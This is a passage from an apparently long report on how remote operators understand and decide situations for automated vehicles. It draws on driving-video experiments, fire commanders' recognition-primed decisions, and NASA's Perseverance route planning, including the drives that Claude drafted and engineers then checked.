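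Participants also filled gaps with what they expected. One who had seen an ambulance predicted an accident ahead, but none appeared. Another described signalling before passing some parked vehicles, although the video could not have shown this. Filling gaps this way usually helps drivers, but a remote operator may not realise which parts of the scene came from the camera.

For the next experiment, Mutzenich wrote three questions for each of 16 clips, one each on perception, comprehension and prediction. The analysis covered 94 licensed drivers, who watched the clips online and typed their answers. Each person saw some clips with a rear-view picture and some without, and some with sound and some without.

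Participants answered only about half the questions correctly. When Mutzenich counted only correct answers they had given with confidence, the scores fell by more than a quarter. Sound made no difference to the scores, and the rear view lowered them slightly.

This result is a poor reason to remove the rear camera. To keep the comparison fair, Mutzenich asked only questions that people could answer from the forward view, so the rear view could distract viewers but not help them. It also covered a corner of the main picture. The experiment does suggest that an unneeded picture takes some attention. Because everyone watched the clips to the end, the study can't show how awareness grew from second to second.

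The same answers raise a doubt about Endsley's three levels. If perception, comprehension and prediction were separate abilities, people who did well on one perception question should tend to do well on the others. Instead, the questions grouped roughly by subject: surroundings, hazards, driving manoeuvres and other road users. But these groups accounted for only 36% of the variation, and 94 people is a small sample for 48 questions.

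### Five seconds to choose a direction

Mutzenich measured decision times in an experiment with 52 drivers, 47 of whom provided usable data. The drivers watched 60 silent 29-second clips showing a 360-degree view around a parked car. Something stood in the car's way or made the route unclear, such as cones, a closed gate or a scooter in the road. Participants pressed a key as soon as they knew whether the car should continue, go left, go right or reverse. They watched half of the clips on a monitor, dragging the picture with a mouse to look around, and half in a virtual-reality headset, turning their heads to look around.

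| | Monitor | Headset |
|---|---|---|
| Average decision time | 5.81 seconds | 4.65 seconds |
| Correct decisions | 92% | 96% |
| Viewing time spent on the quarter of the scene ahead | 67% | 84% |
| Viewing time spent on the quarter behind | 5% | 2% |

Participants were faster and more accurate with the headset, but the comparison overstates its advantage. Some participants were clumsy with the mouse, and operators in real control rooms more often switch between fixed cameras than drag a picture around. Many participants also found the headset very uncomfortable, which matters more over a shift than over 30 clips.

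Eye tracking of 43 of the participants showed that people looked around less in the headset, yet they made better choices. How much people look around can therefore be a misleading measure of how well they know their surroundings when used by itself. The headset's wider field of view, about 90 degrees compared with 60, may have let them check the sides without turning far.

Hardly anyone looked behind, even though reversing was the right answer in nearly a third of the clips. Participants could choose "reverse" by ruling out the other three options. An operator reversing a real car also has to consider where it will go, but the instructions told participants not to worry about that.

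On the monitor, people took about 49% longer to decide to reverse than to continue. Scenes with closed gates took about a quarter longer than scenes with roadworks. In one clip, a security guard stood near the gate, and Mutzenich suspects some viewers waited to see whether the guard would open it. If so, the slower viewers may have understood the scene better than the quicker ones.

Five seconds is best treated as a lower limit. The research team discarded 22 of its original 90 clips because the right answer was open to dispute, and a vehicle is likely to need a person in disputed scenes. Participants had also practised on eight clips, knew that every clip contained a problem and had only four buttons to choose from. They didn't have to judge a gap in traffic, because the car would supposedly wait until it was safe to move.

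### Driving a forklift remotely

In the thesis's final study, five operators remotely drove a real forklift in a working American warehouse, using a system made by the company Phantom Auto. In each of three tasks they moved 22 pallets, once with a flat monitor and once with a larger curved one. They were slightly faster with the flat monitor, taking 93% of the time they needed with the curved one. This is little evidence about the effect of screen shape, because only five people took part and the two monitors showed the camera pictures in different arrangements.

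The difference was much bigger when the same operators loaded a trailer from on board the forklift, which took 53% of the time they had needed remotely. The limited view and the remote controls are more likely causes of the slower remote work than arriving late to the scene, because the operators had worked with one machine in one place throughout. The forklift was a prototype, so better equipment might narrow the gap. Tall loads took about 4% longer than others to move remotely, probably because they hid the neighbouring pallets.

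### A quick answer and a correct one

Few experiments stop people at different moments to test how much they know. Graf's test of a warning sign did, and the scores of participants who had the sign doubled between seven and ten seconds. Together with Mutzenich's results, this suggests that a person can choose a direction in a clear case after about five seconds and still have much to learn over the next five. The scenes and questions differed, so the figures can't be combined into a single curve.

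More recent tests of remote assistance tend to measure the whole task. The times Wolf and colleagues recorded for their two displays included guiding the car as well as understanding the street. In *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025), 23 people helped automated vehicles past roadworks by planning a path, guiding the trajectory or setting waypoints, with up to four vehicles requesting help at once. A total time for that task would include understanding the scene, giving instructions and any wait while the operator helped another vehicle.

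Company figures such as Waymo's average answer time measure how quickly operators respond, but not how often they are right. A useful test would record both speed and accuracy for each request, and also count the requests in which the operator was right to wait.

### Do video viewers stand in for operators?

The task resembles remote assistance fairly closely, since an operator who advises a stopped car also watches a screen and picks an answer without steering. It resembles remote driving less, and earlier research disagrees about the direction of the resulting error. Mutzenich cites a 1997 experiment in which people remembered hazards better when they controlled the car than when they were passengers, and a 2015 experiment in which drivers detected hazards more slowly than people watching a video.

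Working operators should be faster in some ways, because they know the display, the city and the mistakes their vehicles usually make. Experience seems to help a lot even in the driver's seat, where a 2016 study found novices could take eight seconds longer than experienced drivers to regain awareness. But Mutzenich's volunteers knew a new problem was coming every few seconds and finished within 45 minutes. An operator may be in the sixth hour of a shift and busy with something else, and a wrong answer can hurt someone.

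Nobody can say whether the laboratory times are too long or too short, so it seems safer to apply the comparisons between displays to real operation than the number of seconds. UKRI's *Situation awareness during the live operation of remote vehicles* describes a follow-on project at Royal Holloway that would address this problem directly. It aims to measure awareness while people control real vehicles, and to find out how it changes with expertise.

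### Is a replay worth the wait?

A replay shows the operator some of what a driver in the seat would already remember. None of these experiments tested replays, but their results give some idea of how much time one would add. A twenty-second replay at normal speed lasts more than three times as long as Mutzenich's participants took to decide on a monitor. At four times normal speed it takes five seconds, which still nearly doubles the decision time. While watching the replay, the operator may also miss a change in the live scene, such as a cyclist arriving.

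Suppose a five-second replay cut wrong answers from eight to four in every hundred requests. The vehicles would stand still for an extra 500 seconds in total, or about two minutes for each wrong answer avoided. That delay is worthwhile if a wrong answer could cause a crash, but not if it would only cause a detour. Even five seconds may be too long for a car stopped in a fast lane.

The recent past matters most when something in the scene might move, like the guard at the gate, and doesn't help an operator understand a fixed obstacle such as a fence across the road. The operator should therefore be able to skip the replay, and to see the live picture while it plays. Often the operator could get the same information in a second from a line of text such as "Van ahead stopped 12 seconds ago."

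## How do experienced people recognise what to do when they cannot see for themselves?

The volunteers who took about five seconds to choose a direction for a stopped car had never done the job before. People with decades of practice in dangerous work often settle much harder problems in under a minute, and many of them insist that they made no decision. They saw what kind of situation they were in and knew what to do. The psychologist Gary Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision, in which a person recognises a situation as typical and takes the action that goes with it.

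Klein's model came from fire commanders who could see, hear and feel the fire. A later study followed the commanders of a huge forest fire, whose position was closer to a remote operator's because they learned most of what they knew about the fire from other people.

### From recognition to action

Klein (1993), in *A Recognition-Primed Decision (RPD) Model of Rapid Decision Making*, explains the steps with a fire in a four-storey apartment building. The commander saw no smoke from outside, went down to the basement and found flames climbing the laundry chute. He recognised a fire in a vertical shaft that had only just started. That recognition supplied four things at once:

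- **Goals he could reasonably achieve.** There was still time to put the fire out before it spread.
- **Cues that mattered.** He needed to know how far up the chute the flames had climbed.
- **Expectations.** His crews should be able to get above the fire in time.
- **A typical action.** He sent teams with hoses to the first and second floors.

The expectations also serve as a check on the diagnosis. The crews reported that the fire had already passed them. The commander walked back to the front, saw smoke under the eaves, and pictured the fire reaching the fourth floor and pushing smoke down the hall. He recognised a different type of fire and changed his goal. He stopped trying to extinguish it, called for more crews and began a search and rescue. The front stairway, which he had ignored until then, became the main way out.

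*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes an officer who led his men into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He could not explain this, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that the heat, the quiet and the effect of the water did not fit together as they normally do. Someone watching through a camera might have seen that the water was not working well, but would have missed the heat and probably the quiet.

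If there is time, an experienced person tests the typical action by imagining how it would play out (mental simulation) before taking it. If it goes well, they act. If they foresee a problem, they try to repair the plan, and if they can't, they reject it and consider the next most typical action. They take the first plan they expect to work, without looking for the best one. If there is no time for mental simulation, they already have a reasonable action ready.

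A rescue from the 1988 report shows the whole sequence. A semi-conscious woman who had jumped from a highway overpass was hanging face down from the metal supports of a road sign, and two firefighters were holding her arms and legs. Their commander first considered the standard rescue harness, but it fastens from the front, and he imagined that turning her over would endanger her and the crew. He rejected attaching it from behind because he thought it would strain her back. A second standard device, a strap, had the same drawbacks, and every other way he thought of to use it was too complicated to talk the crew through. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind with one buckle. Less than a minute after arriving, he ordered one.

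He considered the options one at a time, without comparing them. In his mental simulation, he also overlooked that ladder belts fit sturdy firefighters in thick coats. The woman was slim and slid through the belt, but another crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that a plain rope tied to her wrists would have been simpler. He had not thought of rope because firefighters no longer considered it a main rescue tool.

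### The interviews behind the model

Klein and colleagues did this founding study in 1985. They interviewed 26 fire officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, about 32 difficult incidents. They drew up a timeline from each account and marked every point where the officer could have acted differently, which gave them 156 decision points.

At 127 of the 156 decision points (81%), the commanders recognised the situation and acted without considering an alternative. They compared options at 18 points (under 12%) and had to invent a course of action at the remaining 11. They made 132 of the decisions in less than a minute. The researchers had guessed that commanders under time pressure would compare only two options, and had considered even this a radical idea.

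Eight of the 18 comparisons came from one fire, at a pumping station where an oil tank had ruptured in midwinter. The local fire chiefs had never seen anything like it. They argued over every step, spent the third day just planning, and needed a week to contain the fire. Consultants who had fought fires of that size saw immediately what to do. Although the chiefs also had more time and decided as a group, the contrast suggests that experience helps mainly in situations like ones a person has faced before.

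The study has obvious weaknesses. The officers rarely felt they had chosen anything and usually couldn't name an alternative, so the interviewers asked what a novice might have considered and sometimes suggested the options themselves. The accounts relied on memory, and the researchers didn't formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. Klein argues that anyone who believes the officers were comparing options unconsciously has to prove it, which is a fair rule for a debate but leaves open whether they did. The 1988 report more modestly presents the interviews as a source of hypotheses rather than firm evidence for the model.

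Two further studies recorded people while they were deciding, so they depended less on memory. In *Protocol Analysis of Expert/Novice Command Decision Making during Simulated Fire Ground Incidents*, Calderwood, Crandall and Baynes analysed what professional firefighters said while commanding simulated fires. Cohen-Hatton, Butler and Honey (2015) used footage from helmet cameras worn by British commanders at 33 real incidents. Those commanders, too, often went straight from assessing a situation to acting on it, without visibly weighing up plans. A camera can't rule out silent comparison, but this is better evidence than interviews alone.

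### Are first ideas any good?

Klein and colleagues studied how officers made decisions, not whether the decisions were right, so the 81% is not a success rate. The researchers noticed errors of judgement in some incidents, and a tendency among officers to keep fighting a fire after it was lost.

Chess can be used to test how good people's first ideas are, because stronger players can judge each move. Klein (1997), in *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, reports an experiment in which 16 skilled players thought aloud about four difficult positions. Researchers noted the first move each player mentioned for each position. Grandmasters had approved only 20 of the 124 legal moves (about one in six), but 41 of the players' 64 first ideas (nearly two in three) were among them.

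The players' first ideas were far better than chance, but the grandmasters had not approved 23 of the 64. An experienced person still needs mental simulation, particularly when a mistake could hurt someone. Chess players also see the whole board, whereas a remote operator's first idea may be wrong because something relevant is out of view.

### Commanding a forest fire through other people

Taynor, Klein and Thordsen (1990), in *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting*, studied people who had to recognise situations from incomplete reports. About 20 fires burned close together in American forests for a month, consuming more than 25,000 acres and occupying 4,000 people. Two researchers lived with the command teams for eight days and interviewed 17 commanders, whose median experience was 24 years. They asked about 50 decisions while the fires burned and about another 60 three or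 five months later.

Of the 110 decision points, 88% depended on a report from another person. Taynor and colleagues counted a report only if it was recent, the commander had heard it directly, and it had helped determine the decision. For 55% of the decisions, critical information came from both inside and outside the commander's area of responsibility.

The researchers classified each decision twice, once for how the commander worked out what was happening and once for how the commander chose an action. Commanders used recognition for both in 51% of decisions. In 22% of decisions, they identified the problem instantly and responded automatically. They compared possible actions in 45% of decisions and possible explanations of the situation in 32%. Any comparison put a decision outside the 51%, but 41 of the 54 decisions outside it also involved some recognition.

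In one case, a commander at area headquarters worked entirely from reports and measurements. He judged from the weather, the fuel and the size of a fire that it would outgrow the team fighting it. He waited a day, until the figures reached the level he had predicted, then sent for a more highly qualified team. The team already at the fire disagreed that it needed replacing, and it isn't clear from the study who was right. People on the scene and people at a distance can each have information the others lack.

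### The escape to the creek

Another commander was with his crews, but could see little more than a remote operator might. They were digging a line to stop the fire between steep ridges. For days, a layer of warm air had held the smoke close to the ground, where it hid the flames. Early one afternoon the smoke began to lift, and he saw the fire burning more strongly. At the same time he learned that technicians were about to shut down the radio relay to change its frequency. There would be a temporary relay on a mountaintop, but his radio might not reach it from deep in a valley.

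Neither fact alone required an escape, but together they meant that the fire might change quickly just as he stopped hearing about it. He said this made "warning bells go off".

He spent the next 20 to 30 minutes preparing. He knew the wind direction and that a creek at the bottom of the slope would give shelter. Observers at three places above him reported no immediate fire activity. He most feared fire below his crews, because sparks could cross the ridge and start a new fire on their side. He asked for a helicopter to look for one, and told the crews how they would get out if they had to.

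Soon afterwards an observer radioed that there was a white puff of smoke on their side of the ridge. The commander couldn't be sure what this meant. One of his sources was more than a mile away, and the sources might not have been talking about the same piece of ground. Then his own scout reported smoke below them. He ordered everyone down to the creek at once. An observer warned that the fire was coming, and then the commander heard it roar.

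This example shows the model's steps. The lifting smoke and the loss of the radio were the cues, and safety replaced digging as the goal. He expected any serious danger to come from below, so he knew which report to listen for. He had already planned the escape, and one more message was enough to start it. He acted before he was certain. Going down to the creek needlessly would have lost them some work, while staying too long could have killed 80 people.

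He made some of his next decisions immediately and others by comparing options. He noticed the resting crews looking around at the fire, and immediately put them to work clearing brush. This kept them from becoming alarmed and made room for their emergency shelters. Then he had to decide whether to stay there. A bare cliff protected one side of the spot, but burning logs might roll off it. He couldn't get a view from the air, so he sent a scout, who found a more open, gravelly place downstream. He weighed the two places for several minutes, then moved everyone downstream. Later he compared two routes back to camp, one along the creek and one up a steep ridge.

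On the same afternoon, the man relied on recognition when delay was dangerous and compared options when he had a few minutes and two workable choices. In his 1993 chapter, Klein recommends comparing options when people need the best answer rather than an adequate one, and warns that relying on recognition in those cases can lead to "tunnel vision and self-deception".

### Judging a report by its source

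Most of the forest commanders had worked in the same teams for years, an advantage that a remote operator may lack. They knew what their teammates were trying to do, and Taynor and colleagues judged this knowledge critical to 85% of the decisions. They also knew whose judgement to trust, and kept track of who had said what. One commander heard a teammate describe fire activity over the radio and knew at once that the description was wrong, because it didn't fit where the teammate and the fire were.

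A report is harder to use when the listener doesn't know the speaker. In one of the 1985 interviews, a captain on a factory roof reported that the fire beneath was getting out of control and that the roof was becoming dangerous. The captain had not often worked with the commander on the ground, and felt that the commander wasn't taking the warning seriously, so the captain climbed down and repeated it face to face. Part of the problem was that the roof felt "spongy", and every roof feels spongy to an inexperienced person. The commander went up to feel it himself, and then ordered everyone off.

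A remote operator can't go up on the roof, and a machine's messages are reliable in different ways from a colleague's. Cameras and positioning systems can show exactly which ground a warning refers to, which would have removed the creek commander's doubt about his distant observer. But the captain noticed that the commander had misunderstood and found another way to get the message across. An ADS can refuse an unsafe path, but it has no general way to detect that the operator has misread the scene.

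The forest commanders could also rely on crews to fill in details sensibly, so they told them what to achieve and seldom how. An operator who tells a car that a lane is open can't assume that the software will detect everything the advice leaves out. The forest study is therefore good evidence about how people come to understand a situation from reports, but weaker evidence about how they supervise a machine.

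### Does distance make recognition rarer?

Klein's figures from several studies show why the gap between the forest commanders' 51% and the roughly 80% in the founding study doesn't prove that people recognise less when they can't see for themselves.

| Who made the decisions | Decision points | Handled by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Urban fire commanders, 1985 study | 156 | 80% |
| Experienced urban commanders, second study | 48 | 58% |
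| Novice urban commanders, second study | 33 | 46% |
| Forest fire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in their first ten days of training | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The experienced commanders in the second study were also at the scene, but their share was only 58%, so distance can't explain the 22-point drop. Klein attributes the higher figure to the inclusion of trivial decisions, although the 1988 report describes its decision points as non-trivial. For decisions about fighting the fire rather than managing people, the forest commanders' share was 56%, almost the same as the 58% at urban fires.

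The samples of decisions are also small, so the gap between 58% and 51% could easily be due to chance. So could the gap between experienced commanders and novices, although it is in the direction the model predicts.

Taynor and colleagues warn that the founding study classified decisions more coarsely. It did not separate diagnosis from action, so a commander who weighed two explanations and then acted without comparing plans would have counted as using recognition. But only five forest decisions fit that description. Counting them would raise the 51% to 55%, so the coarser classification explains only a little of the gap.

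Time probably explains more. The median decision took about a minute in the founding study, and between five minutes and an hour in the forest fire study. People with more time can compare options. The timing of the interviews may also have had an effect. Instant, automatic decisions made up 38% of those commanders described during the fire and 23% of those they described months later, though this difference was not statistically significant.

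The forest commanders also handled organisational problems, such as fitting new staff into a team without offending them. These made up 28% of their decisions. They compared possible actions in 61% of the organisational decisions, against 38% of those about their own specialist work. Taynor and colleagues suggest that the commanders had less expertise in organisational matters. Such problems may also have fewer typical answers.

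The commanders used recognition to identify the situation at 68% of the decision points, but to settle on an action at only 55%. They apparently had more trouble deciding what to do than working out what was happening. This suggests that a lack of direct sight was not the main obstacle, since it should have affected diagnosis most. But the study can't show that distance is harmless, because 88% of the decisions depended on other people's words, leaving too few made by direct sight for a comparison. A proper test would give the same experienced people similar situations on the scene and through a screen, and measure whether they were right.

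Distance could still matter by changing the form in which information arrives. Klein found that people rely more on comparison when their data consist of abstract letters and numbers instead of things they can perceive, and when they have to justify their choice. A remote operator who sees a map symbol and a fault code may have to work out what someone watching clear video would recognise immediately.

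### When a good story is wrong

Experienced people don't always recognise a situation at once. When the clues conflict, they may try to build a story that explains them all, using mental simulation to work out what has happened instead of what will happen next. A remote operator who joins a scene late often has to do this.

Klein's example is a Libyan airliner that lost its way and strayed over Israeli-held territory in 1973. The Israeli general in charge, who was on the ground, was at first willing to treat it as a commercial flight off course. Then it seemed to prepare for landing, but turned away and flew west. The general tried and failed to imagine why an honest pilot would do that, and concluded that the flight was not legitimate. Israeli fighters forced it down, and more than 100 people died.

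Klein thinks it is hard to name a better strategy even in retrospect, but that seems too generous. Failing to imagine an innocent explanation is weak evidence that there isn't one, especially for someone who can't see into the cockpit and knows little about what its crew can see. The general could have treated that failure as a sign that information was missing. Similarly, an operator who can't think why a person is standing in the road has learned very little about what that person will do next.

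Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, examined the causes of 25 decisions that researchers had labelled as poor. Lack of experience was by far the most common, followed by late information and then by a habit of explaining away each clue that contradicted a mistaken belief. The last two are easy to imagine in remote work, where a delayed report can fit an outdated picture of the scene, and an operator can blame one odd detail on the camera and another on the software.

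### When does experience deserve trust?

In 2009 Klein, who had spent his career studying experts whose intuition worked, published a paper with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist and Nobel laureate who had spent much of his career studying how intuition goes wrong. They wanted to find out where they disagreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* concludes that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for cues to predict what happens, and the person must have had a real chance to learn those regularities through practice and good feedback. Confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

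Urban firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. When water reaches the source of a fire, the smoke should turn whitish within 30 to 60 seconds. At the factory with the spongy roof, the commander saw no white smoke after about half a minute and began to doubt that he had found the source. Commanders who see this link between water and smoke at hundreds of fires get clear feedback each time, soon enough to remember what led to it.

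Remote assistance probably meets the first condition in part. Cones, closed gates and double-parked vans recur, and an operator can learn which objects a particular company's software tends to misread. But the ADS requests help when it can't handle a situation, and as the software improves, it handles the familiar ones without help. The falling share of unusual static obstacles in Motional's remote interactions suggests this. The operator may then get fewer but stranger requests. A software update can also change the errors that the operator has learned to expect. Taynor and colleagues noted that a fire is more predictable than an enemy in battle because it doesn't plan. Like an enemy, other road users plan and respond to what the car does.

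The second condition looks harder to meet. When Waymo's operators return to the pool, they know that the car has used their answer, but not necessarily whether it was right. One operator gave a Waymo car wrong information before it passed a stopped school bus, and could have seen the car move off just as it would have after a correct answer. Even an operator who keeps watching will see no harm from most wrong answers, because the street happens to be empty or another driver brakes.

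Feedback can also be incomplete. If an operator tells a car to wait for a pedestrian who then stays on the kerb, the operator never finds out whether it would have been safe to go. If the ADS rejects a suggested path, the operator may not know whether the path was bad or a cyclist had just appeared. An operator could become faster and more confident over thousands of such requests while learning little about when to hesitate.

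Years in the job are therefore a poor measure of a remote operator's expertise unless the company also tells operators how their answers turned out. The follow-on project at Royal Holloway may show how much experience helps in this work. The forest study can't be used to judge this, because its commanders had spent decades on the ground before they had to rely on other people's reports. Many could picture a ridge from a few words over the radio because they had stood on ridges like it. A remote operator who has driven for years can use that experience to picture a street, but not to predict what an ADS will do there.

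A company can supply some of the missing feedback. Klein recommends reviews that show people how and why they misjudged a situation, instead of only pointing out the mistake. For a remote operator, such a review could include a recording of what the car did in the minute after the operator answered. The most useful recordings would probably be those in which the car rejected the advice, braked sharply soon after accepting it, or waited for something that never happened. Reviews should also include some ordinary successes, because an operator who sees only failures might learn to hesitate every time. Simulators can add rare cases and show their outcomes (a later section deals with training).

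## How are plans made and revised from afar?

The people who plan drives for NASA's Mars rovers receive a record after each drive of what the rover did with their instructions, feedback that operators of driverless cars often lack. But the record arrives too late to save a drive that is going wrong. Buntz (2026), in *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*, puts the one-way signal time at roughly 4 to 24 minutes, depending on the planets' positions.

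On 10 December 2025, the Perseverance rover drove 246 metres in two and a half hours, or about 100 metres an hour. If a signal takes 20 minutes each way, someone on Earth who responded to a problem as soon as the data arrived could not stop the rover until 40 minutes after the problem began. By then it could have driven another 65 metres. The planners therefore have to decide beforehand what the rover should do and what it may decide for itself.

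### One planning cycle

A planning cycle begins with the rover's latest pictures and reports on its condition. Planners combine these with images and slope maps made from orbit. The rover's pictures show the nearby ground clearly, but rocks and ridges hide what lies beyond. The orbital images cover the whole route in less detail.

Planners for NASA's Perseverance rover look for bedrock, boulder fields, sand ripples and steep slopes, and then draw a route as a series of waypoints, fixed locations where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), an announcement by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover, gives 100 metres as the usual maximum distance between waypoints. Planners can also mark "keep-in zones", the only areas where the rover's self-driving software may pick routes, according to NASA's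 *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI*.

Before sending the commands, the team runs them through a digital twin, a detailed computer model of the rover. The twin predicts where the rover will be at each stage and what hazards it will meet. If the prediction shows a problem, the team changes the route and runs the simulation again. They then transmit the plan through NASA's network of large radio antennas.

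During the drive, the rover's navigation software (AutoNav) photographs the ground, builds a 3D map of hazards and steers between the planners' waypoints, which therefore serve more as goals than as steering instructions. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that Perseverance has covered more than 90% of its total distance this way. Spirit and Opportunity, the first Mars rovers with an AutoNav system, used it for about 5% of theirs.

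After a drive, the planners compare the planned route with the actual one. The two can differ without there being an error, for example if AutoNav went around a rock that the orbital images did not show. To find out why they differ, planners can replay the drive in an animation that shows the paths the software considered at each moment. According to JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, this shows them why the rover chose one path over the others.

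Planners can also check how much the wheels slipped. Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, give the formula that the rover uses:

slip = (distance between the position estimated from the wheels and the position estimated from the cameras) ÷ (distance estimated from the wheels)

If the wheels turn far enough to carry the rover 10 metres, but the cameras show that it moved only 7, the slip is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3. If slip is high on ground that looked firm, operators have reason to avoid similar ground in the next plan.

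The next plan also needs a correct starting point. The rover's estimate of its position becomes less certain the further it drives, and for most of the mission, people on Earth had to locate it on the map again. Universe Today's *NASA Let AI Drive The Perseverance Rover For Two Days* notes that each correction takes a full communication cycle between Earth and Mars. JPL's October 2026 report describes newer software that lets the rover check its position against orbital maps during a drive.

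### The drives that Claude planned

In December 2025, JPL's engineers had Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, draw the route for the Perseverance rover. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December along the rim of Jezero Crater. JPL calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world.

The engineers gave Claude information from their years of driving the rover. Claude then analysed orbital images and slope data, identified the hazards and joined ten-metre segments into a path. It criticised its own draft, revised the waypoints and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers ran these commands through the digital twin and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, which are the values a rover reports about its state.

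Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the engineers made only minor changes when they reviewed the route. Its one example is a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. Ground-level pictures, which Claude did not have, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images, so the drivers divided that part of the route more precisely.

Human planners normally use both orbital images and pictures from the rover. Claude lacked the rover's pictures, and the one published correction depended on them, which qualifies JPL's statement that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. JPL's announcement also describes a route created "without the input of human route planners", but NASA's map of the second drive shows that human drivers set the opening stretch using the rover's pictures of the ground ahead.

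Both drives succeeded, but their success is weak evidence that the waypoints were good. The engineers had corrected and simulated the draft, the keep-in zones limited where the rover could go, and AutoNav steered around obstacles, so a mediocre route might have succeeded too. The drives do show that an AI model can produce a usable draft for a team that checks it carefully.

The engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve route-planning time. This is a forecast, reported by the company that sells the model. The saving would shrink if planners had to check each draft as closely as they would have examined the ground when drawing the route themselves. In a fairer test, planners and the model would draft routes over the same ground, and reviewers who didn't know who had drafted each route would count the errors and time the corrections.

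It is unclear how much JPL has used Claude for route planning since then. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reported in August that NASA was testing an AI tool for preparing routes, but this may refer to the December drives. In October, when Perseverance broke the distance record for driving on another world, JPL still said that planners on Earth chose the waypoints.

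### What a digital twin can catch

A digital twin is useful for finding mistakes in the commands themselves, such as an instruction that the rover's software won't accept, a turn that leaves the rover facing the wrong way, or a path that runs into a boulder on the map. Someone reading through hundreds of commands could easily miss these errors, but the twin will reveal them every time if its model of the rover is accurate.

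The simulation can't reveal a hazard that is missing from its model of the ground. A thin crust over loose sand can look like firm soil in every available picture. The simulated rover would then cross it without trouble, and all 500,000 variables could look normal because they all depend on the mistaken assumption that the ground is firm. Having so many variables lets engineers check the rover's behaviour thoroughly, but it doesn't show how well they know the terrain.

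The best-known example of a rover trapped by unexpected ground is Spirit, which sank into soft soil in 2009. Engineers on Earth sent it careful sequences of wheel movements for months but could not free it, and NASA eventually gave up.

Engineers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison have since found a flaw in how space agencies test rovers. Mars has about 38% of Earth's gravity and the Moon about 16%. To allow for this in tests on Earth, engineers have held up part of the rover's weight, built a lighter rover, and used special artificial soils (Negrut, 2025). Universe Today's *Sand Reacts Differently In Lower Gravity And Could Entrap Rovers More Easily* explains that the first two methods reduce the rover's weight but not the sand's. On Earth, the sand's own weight presses its grains together more firmly, which helps them support a wheel. A rover that crosses a test bed easily may therefore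 sink on Mars.

The Wisconsin engineers found the flaw with computer simulations, so their result partly relies on the kind of tool it is meant to correct. But *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites physical evidence from experiments on aircraft flying arcs that briefly reduce gravity. In these experiments, wheels had less grip and sank deeper than in ground tests with the same wheel load.

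Universe Today suggests that this flaw might be why Spirit got stuck. The flaw may have contributed by making engineers too confident about what a rover could cross, but even a perfect test on Earth would not have shown them that the soil was soft at that spot.

### Learning from the rover's own wheels

Another way to improve a terrain model is to learn from ground the rover has already crossed. Chiu and colleagues collected data from about 500 Martian days of Perseverance's driving, covering 45 km and including 43,000 images. They trained a program to predict the amount of wheel slip from a picture of the ground.

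The program makes a low, a middle and a high estimate of slip for each patch of ground. The patch's danger score is the larger of two numbers, the middle estimate and the gap between the low and high estimates. Suppose two patches both have a middle estimate of 0.1. For the first, the low and high estimates are 0.05 and 0.15, so the score is 0.1. For the second, they are 0 and 0.6, so the score is 0.6. The rover would avoid the second patch because its slip is so uncertain.

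In tests on pictures from Mars, the program scored 0.874 on a standard measure of how well it separates good ground from bad, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best existing method it was compared with scored 0.816. The improvement is useful, but Perseverance has rarely slipped badly, because its planners and software avoid ground that looks risky. The program has therefore had few examples of the most important kind of ground, which looks safe but isn't, and more driving won't easily fill that gap.

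Chiu and colleagues also tried the program on a test rover on Earth that matches Perseverance's weight on Mars. This showed that the program could work with the rover's navigation software. It could not show how well the rover would avoid getting stuck on Mars, because Earth's gravity still acted on the soil under the test rover.

Research simulators often leave out communication, computing and energy limits as well as soil. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Simulation for Planetary Robotic Perception and Autonomy*, reviewed 24 simulation projects published since 2020. Only one dealt with communication, and it showed only whether the signal had a clear line of sight. One tested the limits of onboard computing, and five covered energy use in some form. Testing a new planning method in most of these simulators therefore won't show whether it still works when the battery is low or an answer from Earth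 arrives late. The review excluded space agencies' internal tools, so it doesn't show what JPL's digital twin leaves out.

### Plans made in seconds

An operator helping a stopped car makes a small plan, often with a single input, because there is no time to build a detailed model of the street. The car then checks the plan. The form of the input affects how long the plan takes and what it can achieve.

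In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml compared three methods at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Their 18 participants were 19 to 35 years old and held German driving licences. They watched videos of six situations in which a car had supposedly asked for help, including roadworks, junctions and narrow streets. Below the video, a touchscreen showed the road from above, with the obstacle as a blue rectangle.

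Participants solved all six situations with each method. They corrected the car's perception by pressing a button to classify the obstacle as "free", "static object" or "dynamic object". They guided its trajectory by drawing a path with a pen. They set waypoints by tapping a series of dots for the car to follow.

| | Correcting perception | Drawing a path | Setting waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 28.1 seconds | 33.6 seconds | 36.3 seconds |
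| Workload, from 1 (low) to 21 (high) | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| Usability (higher is better) | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 |

Participants found correcting perception less demanding than drawing a path or setting waypoints. They rated drawing a path as more usable than setting waypoints, which was their least preferred method. The paper's results section reports significant differences in workload and usability, although its abstract reports none. The differences in time could be due to chance.

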